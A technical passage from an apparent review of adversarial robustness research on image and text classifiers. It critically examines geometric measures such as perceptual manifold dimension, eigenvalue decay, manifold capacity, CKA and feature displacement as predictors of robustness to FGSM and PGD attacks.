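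Lee and colleagues motivate the method with a geometric argument. They consider two classes with normally distributed data and a linear classifier, and ask how large an attack can be before the upper bound on robust error exceeds the bound on ordinary error for a noisier dataset. If the noise has standard deviation σ in the ordinary problem and νσ in the robust one, the answer for n training examples is

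ε ≤ (2√n − 1)(1 − ν) / (2√n + 4σ)

With n = 100 and σ = 1, the limit is 0 when the two noise levels are equal and about 0.40 when the robust problem has half the noise. The entries of the class means have a typical size of 1 in these units. Tighter classes allow larger attacks in this model, but the classifier's weight vector always has length one, so its sensitivity stays the same as the spread shrinks. A deep network can become more sensitive as its classes tighten.

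Lee and colleagues report that their AvMixup defence significantly improves robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet. Naseer and colleagues later reduced the defence's accuracy, so at least part of the reported robustness came from testing it against weak attacks.

Mixing different images during adversarial training raises the question of when to attack. Mixing two images first and then attacking the mixture is the simplest choice, but Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification*, cite an earlier evaluation in which it was less robust than well-tuned adversarial training alone. Interpolated Adversarial Training, an earlier method, attacks each image separately and then mixes the results, so neither attack targets the mixture that the network trains on. Bunk and colleagues instead adjust both perturbations together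 to make the network's prediction as wrong as possible at the point

λ(x_i + δ_i) + (1 − λ)(x_j + δ_j)

They argue that this lets the attack search a larger region. For a fixed λ, however, the total perturbation is λδ_i + (1 − λ)δ_j, which can be any perturbation within the budget and never exceeds it. The attack therefore searches the same images as when it starts from the finished mixture. Any advantage must come from how the search proceeds or from two further changes. The attack also searches over λ, and the method corrects the label when the perturbations push the mixture closer to one of the two images, which would make the original proportions wrong.

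Bunk and colleagues report consistent gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, including under AutoAttack. These gains are stronger evidence than the FGSM results for mixup alone, and they suggest that blending images can reduce overfitting in adversarial training. They don't show that mixup's arrangement of features provides the robustness, because training on attacks also limits how far a perturbation can move those features.

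## Dimension and spectrum as predictors

Several groups of researchers have proposed dimension, rather than the arrangement of the classes, as an explanation for adversarial examples. Their results conflict, partly because the word covers three different things:

- The dimension of the features is the number of directions in which a network's feature vectors vary over a set of images.
- The local dimension around one image depends only on that image's nearest neighbours.
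- The dimension of a perceptual manifold describes all the possible input images that a network confidently assigns to one class. These are points in the space of pixels, not features.

Measures of perceptual manifolds correlate most strongly with robustness, but much of that correlation could result from how researchers sample the manifolds. Feature dimension correlates with accuracy rather than robustness, and that correlation is positive in some cases and negative in others.

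### Sampling a perceptual manifold

Salvatore and colleagues define the perceptual manifold of a class c as every image x, with colour values between 0 and 1, for which the network's probability p(c | x) exceeds 0.9. Most of these images are not in any dataset, so the researchers generate them:

1. Start from noise, with every colour value drawn at random between 0 and 1.
2. Move the image a small step along the gradient of ln p(c | x), then clip its values to the range from 0 to 1.
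3. Repeat until p(c | x) exceeds 0.9, and keep the resulting image as one sample.

From up to a million samples, they compute the participation ratio and the two-nearest-neighbour dimension. The nearest-neighbour values for networks are lower bounds.

| Set of CIFAR-10 images | Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | – | about 10 | about 20 |
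| Standard network | 0% | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Network from *Fast is better than free* (2020) | 43.21% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | at least 295 to 470 |
| Most robust networks | above 70% | about 250 | about 150 |

A participation ratio of 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 means that the standard network's samples vary in almost every direction. Salvatore and colleagues call this exponential misalignment. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so they conclude that the network recognises as cats exponentially many images that no person would call cats. Consistent with this, the standard network's samples look like pure noise.

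Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, one standard and 17 defended. The more robust networks clearly tended to have perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, although none had been trained to reduce it. The paper plots this relation but gives no correlation coefficient. In the most robust networks, the classes with the lowest dimension sometimes gave recognisable pictures. One network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, classes with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

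More robust networks also had lower participation ratios on ImageNet, where images have 150,528 colour values. The researchers used nine classes and a threshold of 0.8, and included only networks with a clean accuracy of at least 70% to reduce the effect of differences in clean accuracy. A standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000, compared with about 20 for photographs of one class.

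CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, gave similar results. For 32 × 32 images and the captions "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a truck", the participation ratio was about 2,650. At CLIP's normal resolution, a string of random letters gave the same dimension as a meaningful caption. The threshold for inclusion in the set was a similarity of 0.6 between image and caption. Real photographs typically reach only about 0.3, so the set leaves out nearly all the photographs that CLIP matches correctly.

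### The ellipsoid argument

To explain why a high dimension would make a network fragile, Salvatore and colleagues replace the perceptual manifold with a solid ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in the D-dimensional cube of possible images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of these, the image and the ellipsoid's centre are two independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and their squared difference averages 1/6. The second term is the distance still left within the ellipsoid's own directions, and it vanishes if the ellipsoid is large enough.

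With D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. If a class region fills most of the image space, every image is close to it, including photographs of other classes.

This model explains the direction of the effect but not its size. A perturbation within the usual budget of 8/255 has a squared length of at most about 3, so even the full-dimensional ellipsoid is typically too far away for an attacker to reach. The model also explains little about networks near the top of the range. Going from 3,060 to 3,072 dimensions lowers the first term by only 2, so the distance there depends mainly on the ellipsoid's size.

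Unlike a flat ellipsoid, a perceptual manifold that contains any image has, strictly speaking, all 3,072 dimensions of pixel space, whether or not the network is robust. This is because a network's probabilities change continuously with the pixels, so if an image has a probability above 0.9, every image close enough to it in any direction does too. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread over those directions, which depends on how the researchers generate the samples.

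### Does the sampling create the correlation?

The sampling procedure stops as soon as the network is confident enough. A fragile network reaches that confidence after a tiny change to the starting noise, so its samples are still close to that noise. Uniform noise alone has a very high participation ratio. For a million noise images of CIFAR-10 size, the estimate would be about 3,063, nearly the same as for the standard network. At ImageNet size it would be about 131,000, close to the value for the standard ResNet-50.

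The eigenvalues fit this explanation. In uniform noise, the variance in every direction is 1/12, or about 0.08. Salvatore and colleagues found that the eigenvalues for standard networks form a narrow peak around 0.1 and that the samples have a flat frequency spectrum, like white noise.

The squared distance each image moved before the sampling stopped was near zero for the manifolds of highest dimension and about 600 for those of lowest dimension. Two unrelated noise images are about 512 apart by the same measure, so samples from the most robust networks keep little of the noise they started from. Gradient ascent replaces most of that noise and tends to move images of the same class in similar directions, which lowers the participation ratio.

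The estimated dimension may therefore mostly reflect how far an image has to move before the network confidently assigns it to a chosen class. This distance is close to a definition of robustness against targeted attacks, so we would expect the estimated dimension to correlate with robust accuracy even if the shape of the class regions had no effect.

Starting the sampling from photographs of other classes would test this explanation. A fragile network's samples would then be almost unchanged photographs, with a participation ratio probably near 10 instead of 3,060, and the standard network would appear to have the lowest dimension. In one appendix, the sampling starts from photographs, but only to compare distances. The distances from photographs closely tracked those from noise and were slightly shorter. That result supports using noise to measure distance, but it doesn't show that the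 estimated dimension would stay the same.

The confidence threshold causes a separate problem. Salvatore and colleagues note that when standard networks classify a photograph correctly, they often give the correct class a probability of 95% or more, while robust networks typically give it 60% to 70%. A standard network therefore reaches a 90% threshold easily, but a robust network reaches it only on images it classifies more confidently than most real photographs. Gradient ascent has to go further to find such an image, which again lowers the participation ratio.

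Halving all of a network's logits lowers its confidence but not its robustness. With two classes, an image then reaches a probability of 0.9 only if its original probability was at least about 0.988. This shrinks the perceptual manifold and may change its estimated dimension.

Salvatore and colleagues don't discuss either problem, and none of their appendices varies the stopping rule or matches the threshold to each network's usual confidence. A better test would set the threshold separately for each network and keep moving the samples inside the region until the starting noise no longer affected them. The difference between robust and standard networks might remain under this test. The horses and deer are hard to explain by the stopping rule alone, since they show that gradients in robust networks can build images that people recognise.

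### An earlier study points the other way

An earlier paper by two of the same researchers, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), linked a higher dimension to better robustness. It estimated the dimension of similar class regions using random slices through the D-dimensional space of images. The researchers took a training image from another class, chose d random directions through it, and searched within this slice for an image the network assigned to the target class. If the slice must have d* dimensions for the search to reach a probability of 50%, the region's estimated dimension is D − d*. The reasoning is that two flat sets in a D-dimensional space generally meet when their dimensions add up to at least D. In three dimensions, for example, a line and a plane usually cross, but two lines usually miss each other.

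For a well-trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, every class region had an estimated dimension above 3,000. The estimate rose with more training data and wider networks, and fell when the training labels were random. Across many WideResNets with different settings, a higher dimension correlated with smaller drops in accuracy under Gaussian noise and better results on CIFAR-10-C. Averaging the predictions of several networks was an exception, because it raised accuracy but lowered the dimension.

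The two studies measure different kinds of robustness, since Fort and colleagues did not attack their networks. In both, class regions that are easy to reach have a high estimated dimension. Among ordinary networks, large and easily reached regions may come with better training, which also helps on corrupted images. But easily reached regions are a weakness when an attacker is searching for the nearest wrong class. A high dimension can therefore predict more robustness on CIFAR-10-C but less under AutoAttack.

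### Local dimension and the data manifold

Local intrinsic dimensionality measures the dimension of the data around a single point. Researchers estimate it from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by eight, the local dimension is 3.

In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) used this quantity to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones. Their method rests on the idea that natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface, the data manifold, and that attacks push them off it. Salvatore and colleagues object that leaving the manifold cannot fully explain adversarial examples, because other researchers have also found them on it. Detecting altered images is also a different task from predicting which of two networks is more robust.

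Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, use the idea of a data manifold to try to explain why adversarial training affects some kinds of network more than others. An earlier version, *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024), gives typical figures. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training improves robustness by about 40% and lowers clean accuracy by about 8%. For text encoders, which turn text into features for classification, it improves robustness by only about 10% on a set of news articles and slightly raises clean accuracy.

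Their explanation is that training on adversarial examples off the manifold improves robustness, while training on examples that stay on it improves clean accuracy. To locate the examples, they compute the principal components of the clean features at each layer and measure how much of an adversarial example's feature vector lies outside the main components. They compare this with the layer's intrinsic dimension, estimated by the two-nearest-neighbour method and divided by the number of features in the layer. When this normalised dimension is low, a larger share of directions lead off the manifold, so adversarial examples should leave it more often.

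In three image classifiers tested on CIFAR-10 (two vision transformers and a convolutional network), the normalised dimension was lowest at the start of the network, and adversarial examples were furthest off the manifold there. In the text encoders BERT and RoBERTa, the normalised dimension was lowest and adversarial examples were furthest off the manifold in the last layers. The pattern in image classifiers comes partly from dividing the dimension by layer width. Altinisik and colleagues note that the dimension itself first rises and then falls with depth, and convolutional networks often have fewer features in later layers.

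Their training method, SMAAT, is adversarial training that perturbs the features at the layer with the lowest normalised dimension instead of the input. In BERT and RoBERTa that is the last layer, so each PGD step passes through only a small part of the network. On three text datasets, robustness improved by 8.6% to 28.8% for BERT and by 5.8% to 19.0% for RoBERTa. The 2024 version of the paper reports that SMAAT uses 25% to 33% of the GPU time of standard adversarial training, but the 2025 abstract reports a reduction of 25% to 33%, which would mean it uses 67% to 75%.

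In image classifiers the chosen layer is the first, so SMAAT is the same as ordinary adversarial training and gives them no new defence. The work compares broad families of networks that also differ in their inputs, tasks and the attacks they face, so it doesn't show that layer dimension can rank image classifiers by robustness.

### Feature dimension and accuracy

Ordinary image classifiers with a higher feature dimension tend to be more accurate. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, computed the participation ratio of the final features for 52 pretrained ImageNet networks from 13 architecture families, using 2,000 images. Because larger networks also tend to be more accurate, Yadav calculated partial correlations as well, which remove the part of dimension and accuracy that network size predicts.

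| Images used to measure the features | Correlation with accuracy | Partial correlation, controlling for size |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.67 |

These results are about accuracy. Yadav did not test the networks with adversarial attacks or corruption benchmarks, so the results don't show whether feature dimension helps predict robustness once clean accuracy is known.

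The relation also reverses in sentiment classification. Across eight text encoders that Yadav trained to recognise positive and negative reviews, lower dimension went with higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.96. The number of classes may explain this. A classifier needs only one direction to separate two classes, so variation in other directions may not help it, whereas separating 1,000 classes takes many directions.

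Yadav uses two further experiments to argue that dimension causally affects accuracy. In the first, adding noise to the features of three CIFAR-10 networks raised their dimension and lowered their accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94 between the two changes. But noise also destroys information about the class, which would lower accuracy at any dimension. The size of the effect also varied a lot. In a ResNet-18, noise raised the dimension from 9.8 to about 229 and lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. In a DenseNet-121, it raised the dimension by 666 and lowered accuracy by 75.7 points.

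In the second experiment, Yadav kept only the top principal components of the ResNet-18's features. Keeping nine of the 512 left accuracy within 0.05 points of the original, while keeping eight lowered it by about 3 points. Ten class means can differ in at most nine directions, so the network appears to need the directions that separate the classes and very little else. An attack only has to move the features along those same nine directions, and we can't infer from their number how easily it can do so.

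### How fast the eigenvalues fall

The participation ratio reduces all the eigenvalues of the features to one number. Some researchers look instead at how quickly the eigenvalues fall when sorted from largest to smallest. They often roughly follow a power law, with the n-th eigenvalue proportional to n^(−α). With α = 1, the hundredth direction has a tenth as much variance as the tenth. With α = 0.5 it has about a third as much, so more of the variation lies in directions with small eigenvalues.

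The interest in α comes from neuroscience. Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice and found α close to 1 for natural images. *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (Nassar, Sokol et al., 2020) describes the theory behind this result. If the inputs lie on a d-dimensional surface and the responses vary smoothly with them, then in the limit of infinitely many neurons, the eigenvalues must fall faster than n^(−(1 + 2/d)). This lower bound on α, 1 + 2/d, is close to 1 when d is large. If the eigenvalues fall more slowly, tiny changes to the image can cause arbitrarily large changes in the response.

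This theory links features measured on clean images to their sensitivity, a link most geometric measures lack. But even with infinitely many features, fast eigenvalue decay does not guarantee smooth responses, although slow decay rules them out. Real networks have finitely many features, so the eigenvalues measured on clean images do not limit how sensitive those features can be.

In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) checked the prediction on two pairs of ImageNet networks. Each pair had a standard network and an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained networks were a ResNet-50 trained against L2 perturbations of up to 3 and a ResNet-18 trained against L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.5/255. Kong and colleagues fitted α to the 10th through 999th eigenvalues, using about 2,800 images. Across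 the layers, α was higher in the adversarially trained networks, as the theory predicts, but the differences were small and α stayed far below 1 in both kinds of network. The researchers suggest that the standard networks' extra variance in minor directions reflects fine detail in the image, and they found that these networks had more units tuned to such detail. Two pairs are enough to compare the training regimes, but too few to rank networks within either regime.

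*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) varies the strength of adversarial training in smaller steps, across seven versions of GPT-2 Small with similar ability at their task. As the training grew stronger, the participation ratio and a measure of eigenvalue decay shifted in the predicted direction, apart from a small reversal in the participation ratio between two versions of almost equal robustness. The relation is more orderly than a comparison of two regimes can show, but it comes from one text model with attacks on its internal word vectors, so it may not hold for images.

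Ren, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, changed the geometry through training. They train one layer at a time, with a penalty on the difference between a target value and the ratio

(distance between images of different classes) / (distance between images of the same class)

The target is only slightly above 1, so the classes are much less tightly clustered than under neural collapse. Fully connected networks trained this way on MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 lost accuracy more slowly under FGSM and random noise than networks with ordinary training. The smaller eigenvalues fell more slowly under ordinary training, and Ren and colleagues attribute its weak robustness to this slower decay. However, the main attack was only FGSM, and the networks use tanh units, whose output barely changes once their input is large. Gradient masking could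 therefore account for some of the gain.

### Changing the eigenvalues directly

Nassar and colleagues ran the most direct test by adding a penalty that pushes the eigenvalues towards a 1/n pattern. From the tenth eigenvalue onwards, the target is γ_n = κ/n, with κ set so that the tenth already matches. For a layer with N features, the penalty is

(β/N) · Σ over n ≥ 10 of [ (λ_n/γ_n − 1)² + max(0, λ_n/γ_n − 1) ]

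The first part penalizes any deviation from the target, and the second adds a further penalty when an eigenvalue is too large. The experiments used small networks, each trained three times on MNIST and attacked with FGSM and 40-step PGD. They also included whitening one layer, which makes all its eigenvalues equal and so gives the slowest possible decay.

| Network | Change | Effect on adversarial robustness |
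|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 1/n penalty | Higher |
| Three fully connected layers | 1/n penalty on the last hidden layer | None |
| Three fully connected layers | Whitened middle layer | Lower |
| Three fully connected layers | Whitened middle layer, 1/n penalty on the last | Still low |
| Three fully connected layers | 1/n penalty on all hidden layers | Higher |
| Convolutional | 1/n penalty on the last hidden layer | Higher |
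| Convolutional | 1/n penalty on all hidden layers | Higher, by about as much |

In the fully connected network, giving the penultimate layer the desired eigenvalues made no difference to robustness, and it did not repair the damage from a whitened layer before it. Two networks can therefore have similar spectra at the penultimate layer but differ in robustness because of their earlier layers, and measuring only the penultimate layer would miss this.

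In the network with one hidden layer, the penalty also greatly increased the number of directions needed to cover 90% of the variance. Robustness and dimension therefore rose together, whereas the more robust ResNets of Kong and colleagues had slightly lower-dimensional features. Both results fit the theory if the ideal α is near 1, with the MNIST network starting above it and the ResNets below. In that case, neither higher nor lower dimension generally indicates robustness.

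These experiments change the geometry on purpose, so they are better evidence of a causal effect than a correlation across trained networks is. But they are small, and Nassar and colleagues did not use AutoAttack. The network with one hidden layer has sigmoid units, whose gradients almost vanish when the input is large, so PGD may have missed some adversarial examples.

Nassar and colleagues compared their 1/n penalty on the spectrum with Jacobian regularisation, which reduces sensitivity directly by penalising the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Jacobian regularisation gave more adversarial robustness, even though the eigenvalues of the resulting networks did not follow the 1/n pattern.

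## How far features move under attack

The features of a robust network usually move less under attack than those of a fragile one. This movement reflects how sensitive the features are to changes in the pixels, which their geometry on clean images does not capture. But measuring it, like measuring neural collapse on attacked images, requires attacking the network first, and one could then simply count the errors. Movement is therefore of limited use as a predictor. It is more useful for explaining how different networks resist attacks and in which layers they fail.

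### Displacement and the decision boundary

Let Δh = h(x + δ) − h(x) be the change in features caused by a perturbation δ. Because the last layer is linear, a wrong class j overtakes the correct class y exactly when

(w_j − w_y) · Δh > (w_y − w_j) · h(x) + b_y − b_j

The right side is the correct class's lead over class j on the clean image. The left side is the part of the movement that favours class j, and it depends on how sensitive the features are. If we know both sides for every wrong class, we know whether the attack succeeded, so a measure that includes all of this is robust accuracy in another form.

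Most measures use only the length of Δh, which is related to robustness but not equivalent to it, because direction also matters. If the decision boundary is at distance 1, a movement of 3 parallel to it leaves the label unchanged, while a movement of 1.1 straight towards it changes the label.

To make lengths comparable between networks, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, use a normalised displacement:

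d = (average of ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖ over images) / (median distance between the features of two clean images)

A value of 0.2 means the attack moves features by a fifth of the typical distance between images. A second measure, neighbour recovery, is the share of attacked images whose clean version is among their ten nearest clean images in feature space.

Both measures depend on how well the attack works. If gradient masking stops the attack from finding a harmful perturbation, the features may barely move, making the network look stable. Including images that the network already misclassifies could also make it look more stable than it is, because their features may barely move under attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), which follows PGD attacks step by step, uses only images that the network classifies correctly before the attack.

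### Manifold capacity in standard, adversarially trained and noisy networks

Networks can become robust in ways that look quite different in feature space. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) showed this with manifold capacity, a measure from computational neuroscience. A manifold here is a set of feature vectors, such as those of all images in one class.

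Capacity is defined for P clouds in a space of N features, with each cloud randomly labeled plus or minus. A flat boundary that separates the plus clouds from the minus clouds nearly always exists when P/N is small and almost never exists when P/N is large. The capacity is the value of P/N where one changes to the other. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) equivalently describes high-capacity clouds as those that remain separable when projected into a small subspace. At a capacity of 0.2, for example, 50 clouds need about 250 dimensions.

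Clouds that have shrunk to single points have a capacity of 2, the maximum. Capacity falls as the clouds grow, and two numbers describe their size:

- The radius R is the typical distance from the cloud's centre to the points that limit where the boundary can go, relative to the length of the centre's own vector.
- The dimension D is the effective number of directions in which those points spread out.

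Dapello and colleagues combine a cloud's radius R and dimension D into a width, R√D. For wide spherical clouds with randomly placed centres, the theory gives a capacity of roughly (1 + R²)/(1 + R²D). With R = 1, capacity is about 0.12 when D = 16 and about 0.06 when D = 32. Capacity is also lower when the centres point in similar directions.

The comparison covered four ImageNet networks based on ResNet-50. One had standard training, and another had adversarial training with L-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255. The other two, called VOneNets, replace the first layers with fixed filters modelled on the primate visual cortex and add random noise to the filters' output. The VOneNets are more robust than the standard network, although they had no adversarial training.

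Under PGD with small budgets (up to 1/255), the class clouds widened fastest in the standard network, more slowly in the VOneNets and most slowly in the adversarially trained network. Across the four networks and three attack strengths, including no attack, capacity at the penultimate layer correlated with accuracy at 0.89. This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because stronger attacks lower both capacity and accuracy, which creates a correlation even within a single network. Capacity also measures how well flat boundaries can separate the classes, and the last layer classifies by drawing such boundaries.

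In a more informative experiment, Dapello and colleagues made 50 perturbed versions of each of 100 images, using FGSM from random starting points, and tracked the width of the resulting cloud from layer to layer. At a budget of 8/255, the cloud kept about the same width throughout the adversarially trained network. It widened in both the standard network and the VOneNets, so a VOneNet would look fragile if judged by width alone.

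The noise explains why. A VOneNet's noise differs each time it processes an image, so even a clean image produces a cloud of features. At the penultimate layer, these clouds have a capacity of about 0.91 in the original VOneNet, compared with 2 in a network without noise. Under weak attacks, the clouds had about the same capacity as the clean ones. The attacks moved the features, but hardly beyond the range that the noise already covers and that the later layers have learned to handle.

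To test this explanation, Dapello and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell attacked features from clean features of the same image, at the layer where the noise enters. Attacked and clean features overlapped more when the attack was weaker or the noise was stronger. Too much noise also makes different classes overlap, so clean accuracy falls as noise increases. Accuracy under attack is therefore highest at an intermediate noise level.

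A speech network trained to recognise 793 words gave similar results. With noise during both training and testing, it was almost as robust as an adversarially trained version. When the researchers switched the noise off after training, the network lost some robustness but was still more robust than one trained without noise. Its clouds then resembled those of the adversarially trained network. The same weights can therefore produce two different geometries, with some robustness in both cases.

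The noisy networks may look more stable than they are. An attack on a noisy network should average the gradient over several samples of the noise, because the noise makes a single sample's gradient less accurate. Dapello and colleagues averaged the gradient when they measured accuracy but not when they measured capacity, so a better attack might have moved the features further.

Diffusion-based purification is another defence for which distance from the clean image is a misleading guide to robustness. It adds noise to the input and uses an image generator to remove it before classification. In experiments on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that purification increased the L2 distance between attacked images and the originals from about 1.0 to 1.2 to about 3.6 to 3.7. In the feature space of CLIP, purification reduced the distance only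 when it added little noise, and increased it otherwise. Neither distance explained the gains in robustness, but a measure of how strongly purification compresses the space of images explained them much better.

### Similarity between clean and attacked features, layer by layer

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar two sets of features are, can show where in a network the attack takes effect. *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) compared standard and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and two ten-class subsets of ImageNet.

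In the standard networks, clean and attacked features were similar through the first third of the layers, then diverged until their similarity score was near zero at the last layer. This agrees with Su and colleagues' finding that attacked features reach the mean of a wrong class only late in a standard network. In the adversarially trained networks, the score stayed high until roughly the last ten layers.

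The difference between the two regimes is large, but the relation reverses among adversarially trained networks. Cianfarani and colleagues trained ten CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in width, the number of features per layer. Clean and attacked features diverged more in the wider ones, yet these were more robust:

| Relative width | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
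| 1 | 82.39% | 42.92% | 39.5 points |
| 5 | 85.97% | 45.38% | 40.6 points |
| 10 | 87.59% | 48.89% | 38.7 points |

The attack lowers each network's accuracy by about 40 points, so the features of the wide networks move further for about the same number of new errors. Cianfarani and colleagues suggest that wider networks have enough capacity to represent clean and attacked images differently. The accuracy differences are modest, and in the paper's other experiments the widest network scores only 44.2% and 46.3%. Even so, accuracy rises fairly steadily over the ten widths, and these results give no sign that networks whose features move less are more robust.

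They also trained networks against other kinds of attack, including Snow, which adds artificial snowfall in the most harmful places. The network trained against Snow was the only one whose features for clean and attacked images did not match closely, but it still classified 67.35% of test images correctly under that attack.

CKA can also compare two layers of the same network on clean images. Standard networks have a block structure, in which layers within a block resemble one another but not those outside it. Adversarial training replaces this block structure with similarity between distant layers, and the effect grows with the budget used in training. Making the network narrower has a similar effect, although narrower networks are less robust. Strong similarity between distant layers could therefore come from either robust training or a lack of capacity.

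CKA may well also miss differences that other measures detect, because it mostly reflects how the classes are arranged and much less how tightly each one clusters. By CKA, a network trained with TRADES and one trained with ordinary adversarial training had very similar clean features. Su and colleagues found that their neural collapse measures differed about tenfold between these two methods, though in different networks from those in the CKA comparison.

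### Straight paths through feature space

A film clip changes an image gradually, which gives a way to study how features move without an attack. Each frame has a feature vector h_t, so the clip traces a path. Its curvature at frame t is the angle between two successive steps:

c_t = arccos[ (h_t − h_(t−1)) · (h_(t+1) − h_t) / (‖h_t − h_(t−1)‖ · ‖h_(t+1) − h_t‖) ]

A straight path has an angle of 0 degrees throughout, and a right-angled turn has an angle of 90 degrees. Earlier experiments found that human vision makes the paths of natural videos straighter than they are in pixel space, whereas standard image classifiers do not.

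Toosi and Issa (2023), in *Brain-like representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks*, measured curvature in ResNet-50 networks on 11 short clips. Networks with adversarial training and networks trained on images with Gaussian noise both straightened the clips, although they had trained only on still images. The table compares the networks under a very weak attack, with an L2 budget of 0.1. The last two columns are calculated from the published results, with curvature averaged over the clips and given relative to that of the pixels.

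| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of accuracy kept | Change in curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, L2 of 3 | 58.50% | 57.81% | 99% | −16.0° |
| Adversarial, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.80% | 61.40% | 98% | −8.9° |
| Adversarial, L-infinity 8/255 | 48.29% | 47.01% | 97% | −11.6° |
| Noise, level 0.25 | 39.40% | 36.01% | 91% | −7.6° |
| Noise, level 0.5 | 23.75% | 22.21% | 94% | −13.5° |
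| Noise, level 1 | 10.62% | 10.17% | 96% | −19.9° |
| Standard | 75.43% | 52.32% | 69% | +4.4° |
| Extensive augmentation | 75.27% | 53.08% | 71% | +5.3° |
| No augmentation | 64.35% | 28.13% | 44% | +4.3° |
| Self-supervised | 70.18% | 41.73% | 59% | +6.5° |

Across all ten networks, straightening has a correlation of about −0.3 with accuracy under attack but about 0.88 with the share of accuracy kept. The network with the straightest paths has the lowest accuracy under attack, 10.17%, because it misclassifies nearly 90% of clean images. The 0.88 correlation mostly reflects the gap between the six networks trained on noise or attacks and the other four. Among the six, the correlation is only about 0.3. Straightening can therefore distinguish the two groups, but it is a weak predictor of which network within a group is more robust.

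Robustness can also occur without straightening. Toosi and Issa report that a VOneNet, though robust, straightens films only in its fixed first layers. In *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial training straightens paths in both convolutional networks and transformers. The effect did not extend to other types of robustness, or to networks trained for segmentation or next-frame prediction. Their result on other types of robustness is hard to reconcile with the strong straightening Toosi and Issa measured after noise training.

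There is some evidence that straightening itself helps, from an experiment that changed the geometry on purpose. *Learning predictable and robust neural representations by straightening image sequences* (2024) describes networks trained on image sequences with an objective that rewards straight paths. At every attack budget, these networks were substantially more robust than networks trained to give all images in a sequence the same features, with no loss of clean accuracy. The attacks had full access to the networks, but that alone does not rule out gradient masking.

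Any effect of curvature on robustness must be indirect, because curvature doesn't measure sensitivity. It compares only the directions of the steps between the features of successive frames, so multiplying every feature by ten leaves it unchanged. It also covers only the changes that occur in natural films, while an attacker can choose any direction in pixel space.

### When displacement and accuracy seem to disagree

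Ismalej and colleagues report that displacement and robust accuracy can rank the same defences in opposite orders. Their results suggest that the orders differ because the two rankings come from different attacks, so the disagreement does not necessarily mean that displacement measures something separate from robustness.

They trained 48 small fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST images. Three had standard training. The other 45 had adversarial training with one of three single-step attacks at one of five budgets, with three runs of each combination. One of the attacks was FGSM. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, the other two are:

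- An L2 attack, which adds g rescaled to an L2 length of ε.
- An attack that adds g rescaled so that its largest entry is ε. Ismalej and colleagues call it the L-infinity attack. Here it is called the max-scaled attack, because FGSM also obeys an L-infinity limit.

Each network was usually tested on the attack it had trained on. By this measure, the networks trained on the max-scaled attack were the most robust, losing 17.3 points of accuracy at the highest budget (32/255, or an L2 length of 2), compared with 32.6 for those trained on FGSM and 39.8 for those trained on L2. But their features moved furthest, with an average displacement of 0.233 over all three attacks, and their neighbour recovery was the lowest, at 0.30.

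The max-scaled attack is much weaker than FGSM. It moves only the pixel with the largest gradient by the full ε, while FGSM moves nearly every pixel that far. At a budget of 8/255, its perturbations had an average L2 length of 0.163, about a quarter of FGSM's 0.666. The standard networks lost only 5.5 points of accuracy to the max-scaled attack at this budget, compared with 23.2 to FGSM, so a small loss under the max-scaled attack is poor evidence of a strong defence.

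The disagreement disappears when every network faces the same attacks. These are the accuracies at the highest budget:

| Training | Under FGSM | Under the L2 attack | Under the max-scaled attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.8% | 9.2% | 51.4% |
| FGSM | 53.3% | 38.9% | 75.6% |
| L2 attack | 48.5% | 49.9% | 75.8% |
| Max-scaled attack | 19.2% | 24.8% | 74.1% |

The networks trained on the max-scaled attack are the least accurate of the defended networks in every column, which is consistent with their large average displacement. When each network faces only its own attack, features move less after max-scaled training (0.133) than after FGSM training (0.206).

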